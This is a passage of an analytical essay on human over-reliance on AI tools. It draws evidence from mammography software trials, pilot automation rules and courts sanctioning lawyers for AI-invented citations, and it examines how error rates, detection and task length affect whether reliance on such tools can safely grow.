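An organisation can also take people out of a decision before the tool is good enough. Over-reliance then continues, because the managers who made the change are now the ones accepting wrong output.

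A fall in errors is not enough to tell which of these endings occurred. If a hospital updates its software and changes who reads each scan in the same month, its error rate can't show which change helped.

### Breast screening

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved the first such product in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying extra for the use of this software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

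Much of the adoption of computer-aided detection software for mammograms came before the evidence on its effects. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this increase could have been due to chance.

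Eight years later, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. False alarms were now about equally common with and without the software. But radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, so it still had no visible benefit, though it cost more than $400 million a year.

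More worryingly, among 107 radiologists in the second study who read some mammograms with the software and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with the software. The software was not assigned at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed. Still, the two studies together are consistent with radiologists learning to dismiss false marks but not to search carefully where there was no mark. If so, experience reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

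The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer AI in a different arrangement. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. If the reduction in work came entirely from dropping second readings, about seven in eight mammograms had only one reader.

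In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. It measured interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

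Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. These figures imply that it found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. Although AI screening found 1.4 more per 1,000, only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings as interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and others might never have caused harm, so the rise in detection may overstate the benefit to patients.

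MASAI can't show whether the tool, its users or the workflow made the difference. Its software was much newer than the American products, and the trial also changed how scans were assigned to radiologists. The saving in work clearly came from the workflow, since software that only added marks would have left two radiologists reading every scan. The extra cancers may have been found because the marks were better, because radiologists concentrated on the riskiest scans, or both. A trial that tested the marks and the risk-based routing separately could distinguish between these explanations.

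The trial shows that any over-reliance on wrong low scores was too small to outweigh the gains. It did not measure how often radiologists accepted such scores, so we can't conclude that they had become calibrated. MASAI combines two of the four endings, an imposed check and a partial removal of people. Most cases no longer have a second reader, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

### Aviation

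Autopilots are far more reliable than an AI tool in its early period, yet airlines still have to manage how much pilots depend on them. *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) recounts a 1997 talk by Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain. His team had reviewed accidents, incidents and violations, and attributed 68% of the problems to mismanaged automation. The airline had asked him to look into dependence on automation, so we can infer little from this share about ordinary flights. Vanderburgh recommended that pilots choose between flying by hand, using the autopilot and using the full flight computer, and switch to a lower level of automation when the situation called for it.

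In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, similarly warned airlines that manual handling errors had increased, and that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The same year, a working group that advised the FAA reported that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and might be reluctant to intervene.

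The FAA then made some of this compulsory. A November 2013 rule gave the pilot who is not flying an explicit duty to monitor. It also required airlines to train pilots in manual skills, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

Even then, the regulator could not easily tell whether the rules were working. In January 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored automation or flew by hand, and could not determine how often airline pilots flew manually. Similarly, an organisation that requires its staff to check AI output but never tests whether they catch errors cannot easily tell whether the checks are working.

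The early period of autopilot use ended long ago. Airlines know where autopilot tends to fail and have procedures for those failures, but over-reliance persists, which suggests that it isn't only a beginner's problem. Simulator training is a sensible response because it exposes pilots to failures they might never meet in years of normal flying. Most offices have nothing similar, but planting a few known errors in routine work would serve the same purpose.

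### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI. Charlotin stresses that it does not track all fake citations.

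The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. The latest months are probably undercounted, because some cases seem to be added late. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. If this is Charlotin's database, as the similar total suggests, he added more than 200 older cases after the December count.

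Most of the people in the American entries represented themselves, but the entries involving lawyers matter more for organisations. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 such entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The daily rate in 2026 was about 2.25 times that of 2025.

This doesn't mean that lawyers became 2.25 times as careless. Ignoring the delay between a filing and a decision, the number of decisions depends on three things:

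decisions = (AI-assisted filings) × (share with false citations) × (chance that a court notices and says so)

The share of filings with false citations fell only if the number of filings multiplied by the detection rate grew more than 2.25-fold. If filings grew by 50% and the detection rate by 20%, the product grew 1.8-fold (1.5 × 1.2) and the share rose by a quarter. If filings doubled and the detection rate grew by 50%, the product grew threefold (2 × 1.5) and the share fell by a quarter.

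Nobody has good figures for how many filings lawyers draft with AI or how often the errors in them are detected. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, but the survey doesn't show how many filings they drafted with it. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

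This is less of a problem with scientific papers, because researchers can search them for invented references without waiting for anyone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a rise in references that match no real publication. These references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, which is consistent with ordinary authors accepting some AI suggestions without checking them. But growing use of AI could explain the rise even if each user is as careful as before.

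### Have better models or penalties helped?

Early improvements in the models did not continue steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that ChatGPT had offered free users between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

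These error rates are per citation, and a brief contains many citations. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false one at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

Checking that a case exists doesn't catch every error. In 933 of the matters that Demir cites, or 42%, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Demir tested whether AI models would notice that the right authority was missing. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and had to pick what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 items, the correct choice was "none of these." Six text-generating models chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of these items. Most of the models were recent but inexpensive, and Demir limited how much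 reasoning they did, so stronger models may well do better.

Penalties have grown in some cases but are usually small. Vaquill AI found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded an amount above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge who had already imposed sanctions that ended a case also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations.

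A typical fine may be too small to justify the cost of checking. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours, worth $600, and one unchecked brief in ten contains a false citation. Even if the court caught every one and fined the lawyer $3,000 each time, checking would save an average of only $300 in fines per brief. A lawyer who also fears suspension, losing the client or public embarrassment has a much stronger reason to check.

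Liu and colleagues quote judges who say that lighter sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. The judges may be right, but the rising number of cases doesn't prove it, since there might have been even more without sanctions. Comparing similar courts that adopted tougher penalties at different times would give better evidence.

Training and policies haven't always helped either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He was not a novice, and learning of the error did not make him check the rest.

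Courts and legislatures are therefore turning to mandatory checks. California requires its courts to adopt AI policies, and its state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch for its citations. Such rules mostly restate a duty lawyers already have, and they leave the checking to the person who may have over-relied on the AI.

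An automatic check would not depend on that person, but current versions raise many false alarms. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases found 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong, so for every 100 errors, it would catch 84 and wrongly flag about 120 sound citations. A clerk could still check those 200 or so citations much faster than every citation in a pile of briefs. For simple cases, such as a citation that matches no known case, an ordinary database search may be enough.

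Over-reliance has not yet ended in the courts in any of these four ways. The models still produce fake citations, many lawyers still accept them, most of the checks are new or only proposed, and a person still has to sign the filing.

### Incident reports and surveys

Broader counts can't show whether over-reliance is ending, because they have the same problem as the court database. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. All three agreed that 147 of them, or 11%, involved over-reliance. The number rose as AI spread, and over-reliance remained a regular part of the reports throughout the decade.

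The labels were only moderately accurate. One researcher labelled 100 incidents by hand and agreed with the models on 78. The published figures imply that the researcher rejected 11 of the models' 37 over-reliance labels and found 11 more cases among the other 63 incidents. If the same proportions held throughout the database, it would contain around 310 cases of over-reliance, more than twice the models' count. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes a sample with 50 incidents of each kind, not the 37 and 63 that the figures imply.

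Surveys of workers are more recent but also hard to interpret. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that barely any workers verify information from AI. An April survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, suggests that more do. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (Trade and Industry Development, 2026) reports that 35% of the survey's respondents rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it.

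People who don't check a tool's answers don't necessarily trust it. In a survey by Connext Global (2026), only 17% of American adults called workplace AI reliable without human oversight. If both results held for the same group, at least 18% would rarely check a tool they didn't consider reliable. They may be short of time, or expect somebody else to catch the errors. However, the two surveys covered different people, and neither tested what anyone did with a wrong answer.

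### How mature are the best tools?

The best models are still not reliable enough to use unchecked on demanding office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

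The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not have expected this gap. The models also tended to keep their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a model may not be reliable at checking its own answers.

The test covers one organisation's tasks, and a draft can be useful even if it falls short of an employee's standard. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so an organisation like Epoch AI might be nearing the end of the early period for that task but still be in the middle of it for others.

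### Why a better tool can start a new early period

The early period depends on how often a tool errs on the work people give it, and people give better tools harder work. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps, that each goes wrong with probability *q*, and that a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is:

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table compares an old version of a tool with a new one that makes half as many errors per step.

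| Version | Errors per step | Success on 20-step tasks | Success on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| New | 0.5% | 90% | 61% |

The new version is better at both 20-step and 100-step tasks. But if its users move from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the share that fails rises from 18% to 39%. Someone used to the new version on short tasks may therefore expect about half as many failures as they get.

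Real AI agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so success may not fall this steeply. However, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems were weak at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. They also reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Each increase encourages users to hand over work on which they have never seen the tool fail.

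Longer tasks are also harder to supervise. The user has more output to read, a mistake may have happened many steps earlier, and the user may not notice it until much later. A programmer who has learned how a tool misnames variables still knows little about how it might misdesign a whole database.

Breast screening and aviation are rather optimistic guides to how over-reliance on general assistants will end. Software that scores mammograms does the same job from year to year, so researchers have time to run a trial and hospitals have time to decide who reads which scans. A general assistant can move from summarising contracts to negotiating them without anyone buying a new product. An organisation that relaxes its checks on the summaries should therefore not assume that it can relax them on the negotiations, even when the same model does both.
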